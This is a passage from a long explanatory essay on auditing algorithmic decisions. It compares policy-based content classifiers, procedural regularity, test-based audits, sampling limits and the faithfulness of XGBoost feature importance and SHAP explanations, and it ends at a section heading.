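Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are based on a written constitution that describes permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the constitution to generate many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The constitution records which categories the company meant to block and which similar but harmless ones it meant to allow. Readers can't tell from it which ambiguous chemistry questions the classifier will block, because that depends on the generated examples,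 the training and the score at which the system blocks an answer. If the company changes a clause, it has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, takes the policy as input each time it classifies a piece of content. A moderator can change a sentence in the policy and see the effect immediately, which restores one of the main advantages of written rules. The model also outputs its reasoning, so a user who appeals can see which clause the reasoning refers to. But that reasoning is itself generated text and may not be what produced the decision. OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still be more accurate.

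In both systems, a named company can answer for the categories, definitions and exceptions in its policy. If either system blocks a chemistry question, the person who asked it can argue that the policy should allow the question or that the model misapplied the policy. Reading the policy is enough to settle the first complaint, but the second requires testing the model, because two models could apply the same sentence differently.

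## The case for judging systems by tests and procedures

Testing is necessary even when a rule is short and public. A hospital can publish one rule while a typing mistake makes its software apply another. A claimant who has read a welfare agency's rule still can't tell whether the agency followed it in their case. Some people conclude that the form of a model matters less than whether outsiders can test what it does and whether someone is accountable for the results.

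### What source code leaves out

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair.

Access to source code is not sufficient for judging a system, because even experts who read code miss mistakes. Heartbleed, a programming error that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. With a learned model, the code contains the learning method but not the decision rule, which comes from the data. XGBoost's public code, for instance, contains nothing about Rotterdam's welfare recipients. An auditor who also has the model file can see the rule but still needs evidence that the agency used that file.

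Auditors can run the program on test cases instead, but most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. Kroll and colleagues consider black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, the weakest method. A tester who can look inside the program can work out which inputs it treats alike and try one from each group. The invented hospital's three trees have 13 possible combinations of leaves, so 13 test patients, one for each combination, cover every possible patient. Rotterdam's 500 trees have far too many combinations to test each one, so an auditor has to rely on a sample unless an exhaustive proof is feasible.

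Kroll and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property. This is less of an obstacle for boosted trees, which always finish after a limited number of steps, than for the ordinary software around them, such as the code that turns a claimant's records into features.

### Procedural regularity

Publication is not always necessary because an agency can prove some things about a system while keeping it secret. Kroll and colleagues concentrate on procedural regularity, which means that an agency makes its decisions under an announced set of rules and applies them consistently. It requires four things:

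- The agency used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- A reviewer with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If a decision involves a random choice, no interested party controls that choice.

A cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, can help show the first two. The agency runs its model file through a public formula that produces a short code and an opening key, then publishes only the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code or feasibly find a different file that matches it.

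Suppose a welfare agency publishes such a code on January 1, investigates a claimant in March and has to defend the investigation in court in June. The agency gives the judge the file and the key. The judge's expert checks that they match the January code, runs the claimant's record through the model and compares the result with the agency's decision. A match with the code shows that the agency hasn't changed the model since January, and the public hasn't seen any thresholds that people could use to avoid investigation. The method suits boosted trees because their scoring involves no randomness.

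A commitment doesn't stop an agency from losing the file or refusing to reveal its contents, so the law would have to penalize that. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't ensure that a policy is good. An agency could apply a cruel or discriminatory rule with perfect consistency. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. Someone has to examine how the system affects different groups.

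Someone also has to answer for the results of tests and procedures. Kroll and colleagues point out that choosing an uninterpretable system over one that people can interpret and govern is a design decision. A court or legislature can therefore ask the official who made that choice to defend it.

### Validation in place of explanation

A similar argument in medicine is that doctors need evidence that a model works more than an account of how it works. They already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, critics of explanation argue that clinicians care more about accurate, validated advice from a trustworthy source than about explanations. Clinicians may also mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. For example, a high number of recent blood tests may raise a patient's predicted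 risk, but ordering fewer tests will not make the patient safer.

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues made a well-known case in 2021 for relying on validation instead of explanations of individual predictions. Ghassemi still recommends explanations as a way to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks.

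In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote calls a similar approach "reliabilism". Grote considers opacity a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or that clinicians and the model make good decisions together. Researchers can test both directly, but few models have passed both tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* distinguishes accurate prediction, faithful explanation, user comprehension and patient benefit, and warns that evidence of one does not establish another. A hospital that demands validation should therefore want a trial of patient benefit as well as eCART's accuracy figures.

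Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation against its critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. In the 2022 preprint of the article, they call explanation the main tool against losing control of AI, a danger that clinical validation alone can't prevent. Their worry is reasonable, since a model that did well on thousands of past patients may still fail on an unusual one, and a doctor has to notice when it does. Researchers can test whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its errors.

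### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. In the main experiments, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants saw its weights or a black box.

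People who saw the two-feature model and its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments.

The experiments also included unusual apartments that the model overpriced, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this error less than people who could not.

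The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and two results support this. In one experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In another, it disappeared when participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The participants were laypeople estimating house prices for a small flat payment, so the results may not apply to nurses or benefit case workers. But they show that a readable model can fail to help the person using it. The researchers, however, were able to use the model's weights to work out which apartments it would get wrong. Readability may therefore be more useful to someone designing tests than to someone deciding individual cases.

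Data scientists have trouble with these tools too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had plots of an additive model similar to an EBM, and the other five had SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. The researchers had planted problems in the data and asked the participants about the affected features.

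| Planted problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Average age, 38, filled in for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two features | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of federal job listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The false ages produced a visible spike in predicted income at 38, yet most participants did not identify the cause. They did better when the question pointed to the problem. Ten recognized the difficulty when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that people trusted the tools too much, few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many leaned toward deploying a model despite noticing something suspicious. Some did so even when the explanations were deliberate nonsense, though this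 was less common among experienced people.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, found that novices explored interpretability tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. An agency that relies on a readable model as a safeguard should therefore test it with the people who will read it. It could give case workers files with known errors and count how many the workers catch with and without the explanation, while keeping the model's predictions the same.

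### Regulating a lender through a short summary

A regulator has a similar problem when it can't take in a lender's whole model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyze this mathematically. In their analysis, the lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. The regulator sees only a summary, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. It can require particular weights in that regression, and the lender then chooses everything else:

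score = weights set by the regulator × summary variables + remainder chosen by the lender

For example, a company might check how a hiring manager's model treats college degrees but not gaps in employment. If women have more gaps, the model can still disadvantage them. The company would do better to ask for a summary of how the model treats gaps.

The regulator could instead allow only simple models that it can read in full. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better by allowing complex models if and only if

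error in summarizing the disagreement < error in replacing the regulator's ideal model with a simple one

The disagreement between the lender and the regulator is the difference between the scores they would ideally give each applicant. If they disagree only about how to treat credit limits, a summary that includes credit limits captures the whole disagreement, and the regulator has no reason to give up the other information in a complex model. If the disagreement depends on hundreds of variables in complicated combinations, a short summary will miss most of it, and a simple model may be better.

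Blattner and colleagues also show that a regulator should choose the variables for the summary that best describe the disagreement. Many explanation tools instead choose those that best describe the model's average behavior. For a racial gap, the regulator should choose the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they do little to predict repayment.

The test covered about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. It used an XGBoost model with 518 variables, and the lender approved anyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85 percent. The simple models were linear regressions on five variables, and the summaries also used five.

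| Model | Approval gap, majority minus minority | Gap in average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no restriction | 4.5 points | 10.1 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 6.2 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 point | 3.5 points | 0.1142 |
| XGBoost, general summary | 0.9 points | 4.6 points | 0.1025 |
| XGBoost, targeted summary | 0.0 points | 4.0 points | 0.1031 |

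With the targeted summary, XGBoost had almost no approval gap and predicted repayment better than either simple model. But minority applicants' average scores were still 4 points lower, so a lender that used the scores to set interest rates would charge them more on average.

The simple models were also a weak baseline. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to XGBoost's 0.0934, which suggests that the simple models did worse mostly because they used only five variables. Blattner and colleagues did not test an EBM. Their results are therefore good evidence against restricting lenders to five variables, but not against restricting them to readable learned models in general.

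In a second test, the regulator cared only about prediction errors in a recession, and the lender gave recessions a weight of 20 percent. The targeted summary again beat the simple models for the regulator. Weighted by the lender's priorities, the published errors average 0.123 for the simple model the lender would choose, 0.131 for the complex model with the targeted summary and 0.142 for the simple model the regulator would choose. The lender therefore prefers the complex model with a summary to the regulator's simple model, but prefers its own simple model to both.

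The approach also depends on the regulator knowing what to look for and on the lender otherwise wanting accuracy. A lender with something to hide could put it in the remainder, which the summary doesn't cover.

### What a test-based audit needs

An auditor who wants to judge a system by its behavior needs at least four things:

- **Model access.** The auditor needs the model and the code that prepares its inputs, with permission to run as many cases as necessary. Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's welfare model only because the city eventually handed it over.
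- **Representative data.** The test records should resemble the people the system will actually judge, including those with missing or unusual information.
- **Outcomes by group.** The auditor has to compare errors between men and women, or between ethnic groups, and may need sensitive information that the model itself does not use. Blattner and colleagues had to estimate race from people's names and neighborhoods.
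- **Version records.** Each decision needs a link to the model and threshold that produced it. Otherwise the auditor may test this year's model and approve last year's decisions.

*Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. This definition is too narrow, because a version number does not identify who must correct a bad decision. Before the audit starts, the agency should also state what result would count as a failure and who must then change the system or switch it off.

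### Why a random sample can miss a rare harm

Suppose a welfare model wrongly flags 1 in every 2,000 claimants because of a strange combination of features. An auditor checks 1,000 claimants at random. The chance that none of them is affected is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

The auditor will therefore miss the problem completely about 61 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected person, the auditor must check about 5,990 claimants. The auditor may need to see several cases, because one wrong decision may look like an isolated mistake. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least five requires checking about 18,300 claimants.

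A clean result also does not rule out errors. If an auditor finds no errors of a given kind in 1,000 random cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In a city with 30,000 claimants, that would be about 90 people.

Testing takes far fewer checks when the auditor knows where to look. Suppose all the errors affect people under 25 who recently moved and have a missing income record. They make up 1 in 200 claimants, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of them. An auditor who checks 30 people from this group has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error, with about a two-hundredth of the checks needed when sampling from all claimants. Someone has to think of the group first, and a readable model, the file's list of thresholds or a complaint from a claimant can help them do so.

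An auditor with the model can run some tests with little effort, such as scoring a million invented claimants to see whether changing only their sex changes the result. But finding out whether a flag was wrong usually means investigating a real person, which computing can't replace.

This only partly answers the objection that tests cover just the cases someone tried. Good tests reduce the risk of missing a harm but can't eliminate it. An agency also has to keep testing because claimants and records change. Written rules and readable models need tests too, although a reader may find an absurd condition in a ten-line rule without running any cases.

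### Outcomes that nobody observes

Agencies often learn outcomes only for the people they selected. A lender, for example, never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In their recession test, Blattner and colleagues had no outcomes for 50,000 rejected applicants, so they assumed that all of them would default in a recession and none in good times.

Suppose an agency with 10,000 claimants investigates the 500 its model flags and finds errors in 150 cases. It knows that 30 percent of its flags were right, but not how many of the other 9,500 cases contain errors. If it investigates one ethnic group more heavily, it will also find more errors in that group, and a new model trained on those results could learn to target the group again.

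The random checks on unflagged people that discourage gaming can also fill this gap. If 6 of 300 people checked have errors, the estimate for all 9,500 unflagged people is 190, so the model caught 150 of about 340 errors, or 44 percent. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 410. The checks also burden 294 people who did nothing wrong, though they spread the burden of investigation more evenly than the model does. SVB's random sampling would not provide this information, because it covers only people who already match a risk profile.

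Hospitals do observe what happens to patients without an alert, but a correct alert can look false if it prompts staff to treat the patient in time to prevent deterioration. A hospital can avoid this by running the model silently for a while, recording its scores without showing them to staff.

### A person refused a benefit is owed a reason

A claimant who loses a benefit learns little from hearing that the system is right 95 percent of the time, because even if that figure is accurate, their case may be among the 5 percent it gets wrong. They need to know which facts counted against them, so that they can dispute those facts or argue that the facts should not matter.

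Defenders of test-based auditing can reply that the reason for a decision need not come from the model. An agency can use the model to select files to check, and a case worker can then decide on the evidence. If the case worker finds an undeclared second income, the claimant can dispute that finding without knowing anything about the model. This argument is much weaker when the score alone determines the outcome, as in an automated loan refusal. Even when the model is used only to select files, people may reasonably ask why the agency keeps investigating them.

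The reply also depends on case workers judging cases independently of the score. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's prediction overpriced the unusual apartments compared with people who had no model. An agency could ask case workers to reach a view before they see the score, as participants did in the experiment where seeing the weights did no harm.

Defenders of testing also point out that a false reason can be worse than none. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations produced after the fact give people "ersatz understanding", a mistaken sense that they know how a black box works. Like Rudin's objection to imitations, this argument does not apply to a written rule or a readable model that made the decision itself. An agency that lets an unreadable model decide claims by itself must therefore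 have a good test record and also be able to tell each claimant it refuses, accurately, why it did so.

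## Feature importance and faithful explanation

Agencies that use boosted trees usually look for the reasons behind a decision in feature importance. XGBoost's built-in importance measures describe the whole model, while SHAP values describe its prediction for a single case. People can draw false conclusions from these numbers even when the software computes them correctly. An explanation is faithful only if its statements about what the model does, or would do with other inputs, are true, so faithfulness depends heavily on how people describe the numbers in words.

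### Gain, cover and weight

XGBoost chooses each cut by its gain, the amount by which it would reduce the training error. Chen and Guestrin compute it from the two sums that also determine a leaf value. If G is the sum of the gaps in a group of patients and H is the sum of p(1 − p), then

gain = ½ × [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

where L and R mark the groups on the two sides of the cut, G and H without a letter belong to the undivided group, and γ is a fixed charge for adding a leaf, zero by default.

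Suppose 100 patients reach a node in a tree, the model so far gives each a probability of 0.2, and 20 of them deteriorated. The gaps between outcome and prediction sum to 0, because the predicted total is also 20. A cut at a respiratory rate of 22 would separate 40 patients, 16 of whom deteriorated, from 60 patients, 4 of whom did. The gaps would sum to 8 in the first group, where H is 6.4, and to −8 in the second, where H is 9.6. With λ at 1, the gain is ½ × (64 / 7.4 + 64 / 10.6), or about 7.3. If 20 percent of patients had deteriorated on both sides of the cut, the gain would be 0.

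Benesty's table summarized each feature's cuts by gain, cover and frequency. Frequency is the number of cuts, which XGBoost's Python package calls weight. Gain can be the average or the total over those cuts. Cover is the average of H at those cuts, so it depends on the patients' predicted probabilities as well as their number. The cut above has a cover of 16 for its 100 patients, but 100 patients whose probability was already 0.01 would add only about 1 to H.

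These measures can rank the same features differently. The figures below are for a hypothetical, larger hospital model.

| Feature | Weight | Average gain | Total gain | Average cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 120 | 3 | 360 | 5 |
| Respiratory rate | 40 | 12 | 480 | 14 |
| Chronic lung disease | 3 | 90 | 270 | 9 |

Age ranks first by weight (the number of splits), lung disease by average gain, and respiratory rate by both total gain and cover. The trees can split on age at dozens of points, often for tiny corrections, but a yes-or-no feature can separate patients only once on any path. XGBoost's R package reports "gain" as each feature's share of total gain, while the Python package reports it as the average, so two auditors who both cite gain may rank the same model's features differently.

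All of these figures come from the training run, so a feature that helped the model memorize noise earns gain too.

### Dividing one patient's score

SHAP, a tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains a model's score for a single case. It uses a formula from the 1950s by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides the difference between the case's score and a reference score among them.

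In the hospital's original three-tree model, the patient aged 70 with a rate of 26 and a saturation of 93 scores 1.0. A reference patient aged 50 with a rate of 18 and a saturation of 97 scores −2.4. The gap of 3.4 can be divided among the three features by changing the reference patient's values to the real patient's one at a time and noting how far each change moves the score. The features can be changed in six possible orders.

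| Order of changes | Rate | Saturation | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation before age (three orders) | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Age before saturation (three orders) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average, which is the SHAP value | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The order matters because tree 2 uses age only when saturation is below 94. Saturation and age together earn an extra 0.6 that neither earns alone, and Shapley's formula splits it equally between them. In general, for n features,

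SHAP value of feature i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S is a set of features changed before i, v(S) is the score at that point, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Luzio's accounting of leaf values would divide the same gap into 2.2 for rate, 1.2 for saturation and nothing for age, because it credits the question that first separates the two patients. Both divisions add up to 3.4.

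If the reference patient is 70 instead of 50, age gets 0 and saturation gets 1.2, even though the model, the patient and the gap are unchanged. A hospital's report of "age: 0.3" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the reference.

Most tools compare a case with many others instead of one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two ways of averaging over these cases. The interventional version fills in the unknown features from reference cases, even when the combination makes no sense, so the model may have to score a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known features. This avoids impossible combinations but can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. The two versions agree only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey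 conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want researchers to report their assumptions along with the ranking.

### How TreeSHAP copes with hundreds of trees

Rotterdam's 315 inputs have about 10^95 subsets, too many for anyone to apply the formula directly. TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, can treat each tree separately because the score is a sum over trees, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. A tree with nine questions involves at most nine features, which have only 512 subsets, and every other feature gets 0 from that tree. TreeSHAP is faster still because it works leaf by leaf. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that each SHAP value is a weighted sum of a tree's leaf values, with weights that depend on how the chance of reaching each leaf changes once the feature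 is known.

The result is exact, but it is in log-odds. The 0.3 for age would raise the predicted probability by about 6 percentage points if it took the score from 0.7 to 1.0, but by less than 3 points if it took the score from −2.4 to −2.1.

Exactness also depends on how the algorithm treats unknown features. Interventional TreeSHAP uses a set of reference cases, while path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the proportion of training cases that took each branch, which the model file already stores. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is fast, but it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

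Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different values for the same prediction when only the order of a tree's splits changes. Suppose the hospital's tree 2 learned from 1,000 patients, 400 of them aged 65 or over, and that 100 patients in each age group had a saturation below 94. The tree splits on saturation first. For the 70-year-old patient with a saturation of 93, TreeSHAP gives saturation 0.84 and age 0.18. If someone rewrote the tree to split on age first, with the same output for every possible patient, the values would be 0.78 and 0.24.

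XGBoost's developers have merged a new algorithm by Wettenstein and colleagues that computed path-dependent values up to 10.6 times faster than TreeSHAP on ordinary processors. The algorithm keeps the same definition of these values, so they are still inconsistent in the same way.

### What moved the score and what settled the decision

The hospital's model flags everyone with a rate of at least 25 and a saturation below 94, so this patient's rate and saturation guarantee the flag at any age. Together they are a sufficient reason for it. Either lowering the rate to 24 or raising the saturation to 94 would reverse the decision, so each feature is also a contrastive explanation by itself.

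| Question | Rate | Saturation | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did it move the score from the reference? | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Does the guarantee of a flag depend on it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could changing it alone reverse the flag? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who read the SHAP values as reasons for the decision would wrongly conclude that age contributed to the flag, when the patient would have been flagged at any age. They would also underrate saturation. Subtracting its SHAP value of 0.9 from the score of 1.0 leaves 0.1, which is still a flag, but a patient of 70 with a rate of 26 and a saturation of 97 scores −0.2, because the bonus for age also depends on low saturation.

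Age would matter if nurses instead saw patients in order of their scores, because the 0.6 that the model adds for older patients with low saturation could move someone up the queue. The SHAP value for age would then reflect a real effect on how the hospital treats people. Whether a feature matters depends on how the hospital uses the score, which the SHAP calculation doesn't take into account.

### A deciding feature with a SHAP value of 0

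The mismatch can be much worse than in the hospital example. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a small decision tree with three features. If feature 1 is 1, the tree predicts class 1 whatever the other two are. Otherwise it predicts class 0, 4 or 7, depending on those two. For a case in which feature 1 is 1, only that feature matters to the prediction, but the SHAP values are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3.

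Létoffé and colleagues have a second example whose output is a real quantity, like the score of a boosted model, which answers the objection that class numbers are only labels and averaging them makes no sense. The tree gives 1 if feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, it gives 1.5 when feature 2 is 1 and −0.5 when feature 2 is 0. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. When both features are 1, learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel, so feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets all of the 0.25 difference between the output and the average.

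Suppose this output is a score and a hospital flags patients above 1.2. The patient in the example gets no flag, and changing feature 1 is the only single change that would produce one. If feature 1 recorded the patient's sex, an auditor would see a SHAP value of 0 for sex, although the hospital would have flagged an otherwise identical patient of the other sex. If the threshold were 0 instead, the patient would get a flag, and the value of either feature alone would guarantee it. The SHAP values would be the same at both thresholds.

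The exact 0 is sensitive to how often feature 2 is 1. If that were 60 percent of cases instead of half, feature 1 would get −0.05 and feature 2 would get 0.20. Feature 1, which settles the decision, would still rank last.

Examples like these are easy to construct. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva found the first ones by searching small yes-or-no functions. They then proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that such functions exist for every number of features above a minimum of two or three. The proof doesn't show how often the problem affects models trained on real records. Their calculations generally treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is far from true of hospital patients.

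The critics don't blame Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the problem to averaging the model's output, and propose a different quantity to divide:

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise

For the hospital patient, this gives rate ½, saturation ½ and age 0. A feature gets 0 exactly when it appears in no sufficient reason. However, the values no longer show how far each feature moved the score, so a patient barely over the threshold can have the same values as one far above it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant in this sense is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known measure that gives 0 to exactly the irrelevant features can be computed quickly in every case.

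Létoffé and colleagues compared the two sorts of value on trained models, including XGBoost models for three datasets. They took 50 cases from each dataset and measured how well the five top-ranked features agreed, on a scale where 0 means no overlap. When they ranked SHAP values by absolute size, the average agreement for the XGBoost models was 0.17, 0.08 and 0.43. The two measures therefore pick out different features on real data. But the researchers used only a sample of cases, not the whole model, to test whether features guaranteed a decision, so the results don't establish how often SHAP ranks a truly irrelevant feature first.

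### The reply that SHAP only describes averages

Defenders of SHAP can answer that it measures average effects on a score, and that nobody should expect it to identify a sufficient reason. The critics address this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), quoting an influential 2010 paper in which Strumbelj and Kononenko wrote that the method's properties ensure that "any effect the features might have on the classifiers output" will show up in the contributions. The two-feature tree disproves that claim as worded, since feature 1 has an effect but its contribution is 0.

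Critics are right that people have claimed too much for SHAP, but it gives a reasonable answer to questions about averages, such as which features tend to push scores up across ten thousand patients. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compared SHAP with a score that measures a feature's responsibility for an outcome, and found the two somewhat correlated but derived from different principles.

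A lender that presents the largest SHAP values as "reasons for refusal" is making a claim about a decision, and the reply does nothing to support that claim. The lender can test it with little computation by changing the named feature in the applicant's record and rerunning the model. For example, Luzio's rejected applicant would still have been rejected after paying off the whole revolving balance, so the lender should not suggest otherwise in its letter. Proving that a set of facts guarantees the refusal requires searching over all the other inputs, which a single run can't do.

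Another partial remedy is to apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. With the reference patient of 50, this assigns ½ to rate, ½ to saturation and 0 to age, which matches the critics' corrected values. It doesn't work in general, because the functions in the 2023 proof also output only 0 and 1.

### Boosting and correlated features

A hospital that retrains its model on the same records can also get a different feature ranking, even if its predictions hardly change. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, attribute part of this difference to the way boosting works.

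Breast cancer records, for instance, include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which carry almost the same information. The first tree has to split on one of them, and a negligible difference may determine which. If it splits on radius, its leaf values correct some of the error that any of the three could have corrected, and the next tree is fitted to what is left. Caraker and colleagues argue that the remaining errors make radius a slightly better split again, so that over hundreds of trees it accumulates most of the importance. With a different random seed, perimeter could have accumulated it instead.

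One test used artificial data in which five correlated features deserved equal credit. As a single model grew, credit became more concentrated on one of the five. When SHAP values were averaged over separately trained models with the same total number of trees, the concentration stayed flat. A single model with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible feature rankings of all, so making a model bigger does not solve the problem.

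For real data, Caraker and colleagues kept the training records fixed, repeated the whole procedure 50 times, and measured stability as the average rank correlation between the resulting feature rankings. A stability of 1 means the ranking was the same every time.

| Data | Best single model | Average over models that differ only in their seed | Average over deliberately varied models |
|---|---|---|---|
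| Breast cancer, 30 features | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors, 81 features | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing, 8 features | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The varied models come from a procedure called DASH, which trains 200 XGBoost models with different settings, discards the less accurate ones, picks up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. Most of the improvement on the breast cancer data came from averaging, not from the variety of the models, since averaging models that differed only in their random seed already reached 0.862.

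The breast cancer result is an extreme case, from data in which 21 pairs of features have a correlation above 0.9. On California housing, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The single models were also chosen by a fresh search over 30 settings in each run, so some of their instability comes from the choice of settings rather than from boosting itself. Even so, an agency whose data contain several versions of the same fact (income last month, income last year, benefits received) should expect a ranking from one model to be partly arbitrary.

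Zhu and colleagues report that a few extra records can change the leaf values enough to shift some people's SHAP values considerably, even if every split in the trees stays the same. They studied single trees and random forests, but boosted trees also have leaves that rest on few cases.

### Averages describe models that nobody uses

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging changes what the explanation is about. In their scheme, the hospital still makes its decisions with one XGBoost model, and the other models are used only to check whether that model's ranking is trustworthy.

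This limits how well the average can explain a patient's result. Suppose the model in use relies on perimeter and ignores radius, while the average over 30 models divides the credit equally between them. If the patient's radius was entered wrongly, correcting it can't change the result, though the average suggests it could. If the perimeter was entered wrongly, the average understates how much it matters. The single model's SHAP values would be right in both cases, relative to their reference, however much retraining might change them.

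A researcher who wants to know whether tumor size predicts cancer can average feature importance across models, which removes the noise from each model's arbitrary choice between radius and perimeter. An auditor can use the single model's values to explain individual cases and the spread across models as a warning that those values may be unstable. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting unstable features as a group, so that records would list "tumor size" or "recent income" instead of ranking near-copies against one another.

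A hospital could also score patients with the mean log-odds of 30 models. The average of the models' SHAP values, computed with the same reference cases, would then be exactly the SHAP values of the system making the decisions. The explanations would be steadier than a single model's, but the system would be harder to read, because it would have about 2,250 trees compared with about 75 in each model in the experiment.

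### Different kinds of model give different reasons

Switching to another type of model can change the reasons given for a prediction more than retraining does. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained XGBoost, three other tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The study measured the rank correlation between each pair of models' SHAP values, using only the cases where all five models predicted the same outcome (about 68 percent).

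The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 76.8 percent of comparisons, the two models differed on at least one of the three most important features. For 200 Americans on whose income bracket XGBoost and the logistic regression agreed, XGBoost's main features were marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. A fairness auditor who looked only at the top three features would ask about sex for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost.

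The models were not always equally accurate, with XGBoost averaging 82.7 percent accuracy and the logistic regression 79.2 percent. Two models can also agree that someone is above the threshold while giving them quite different scores. Part of the gap between their explanations may come from the software, because Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling method for the logistic regression.

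Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost twice on the same records with different seeds and got identical SHAP rankings, which seems to contradict Caraker and colleagues. But the study used default settings, under which XGBoost does not randomly sample cases or features, so changing the seed should produce the same model. The match is therefore little evidence of how stable the explanations would be after ordinary tuning.

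Models that reach the same answer in different ways should have different explanations, so disagreement between them is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. But the study does undermine the habit of treating one model's SHAP values as the reason a person is risky, because another model from the Rashomon set could have led to a different letter for the applicant.

Different explanation tools can also give different results for the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

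### Tests on credit models

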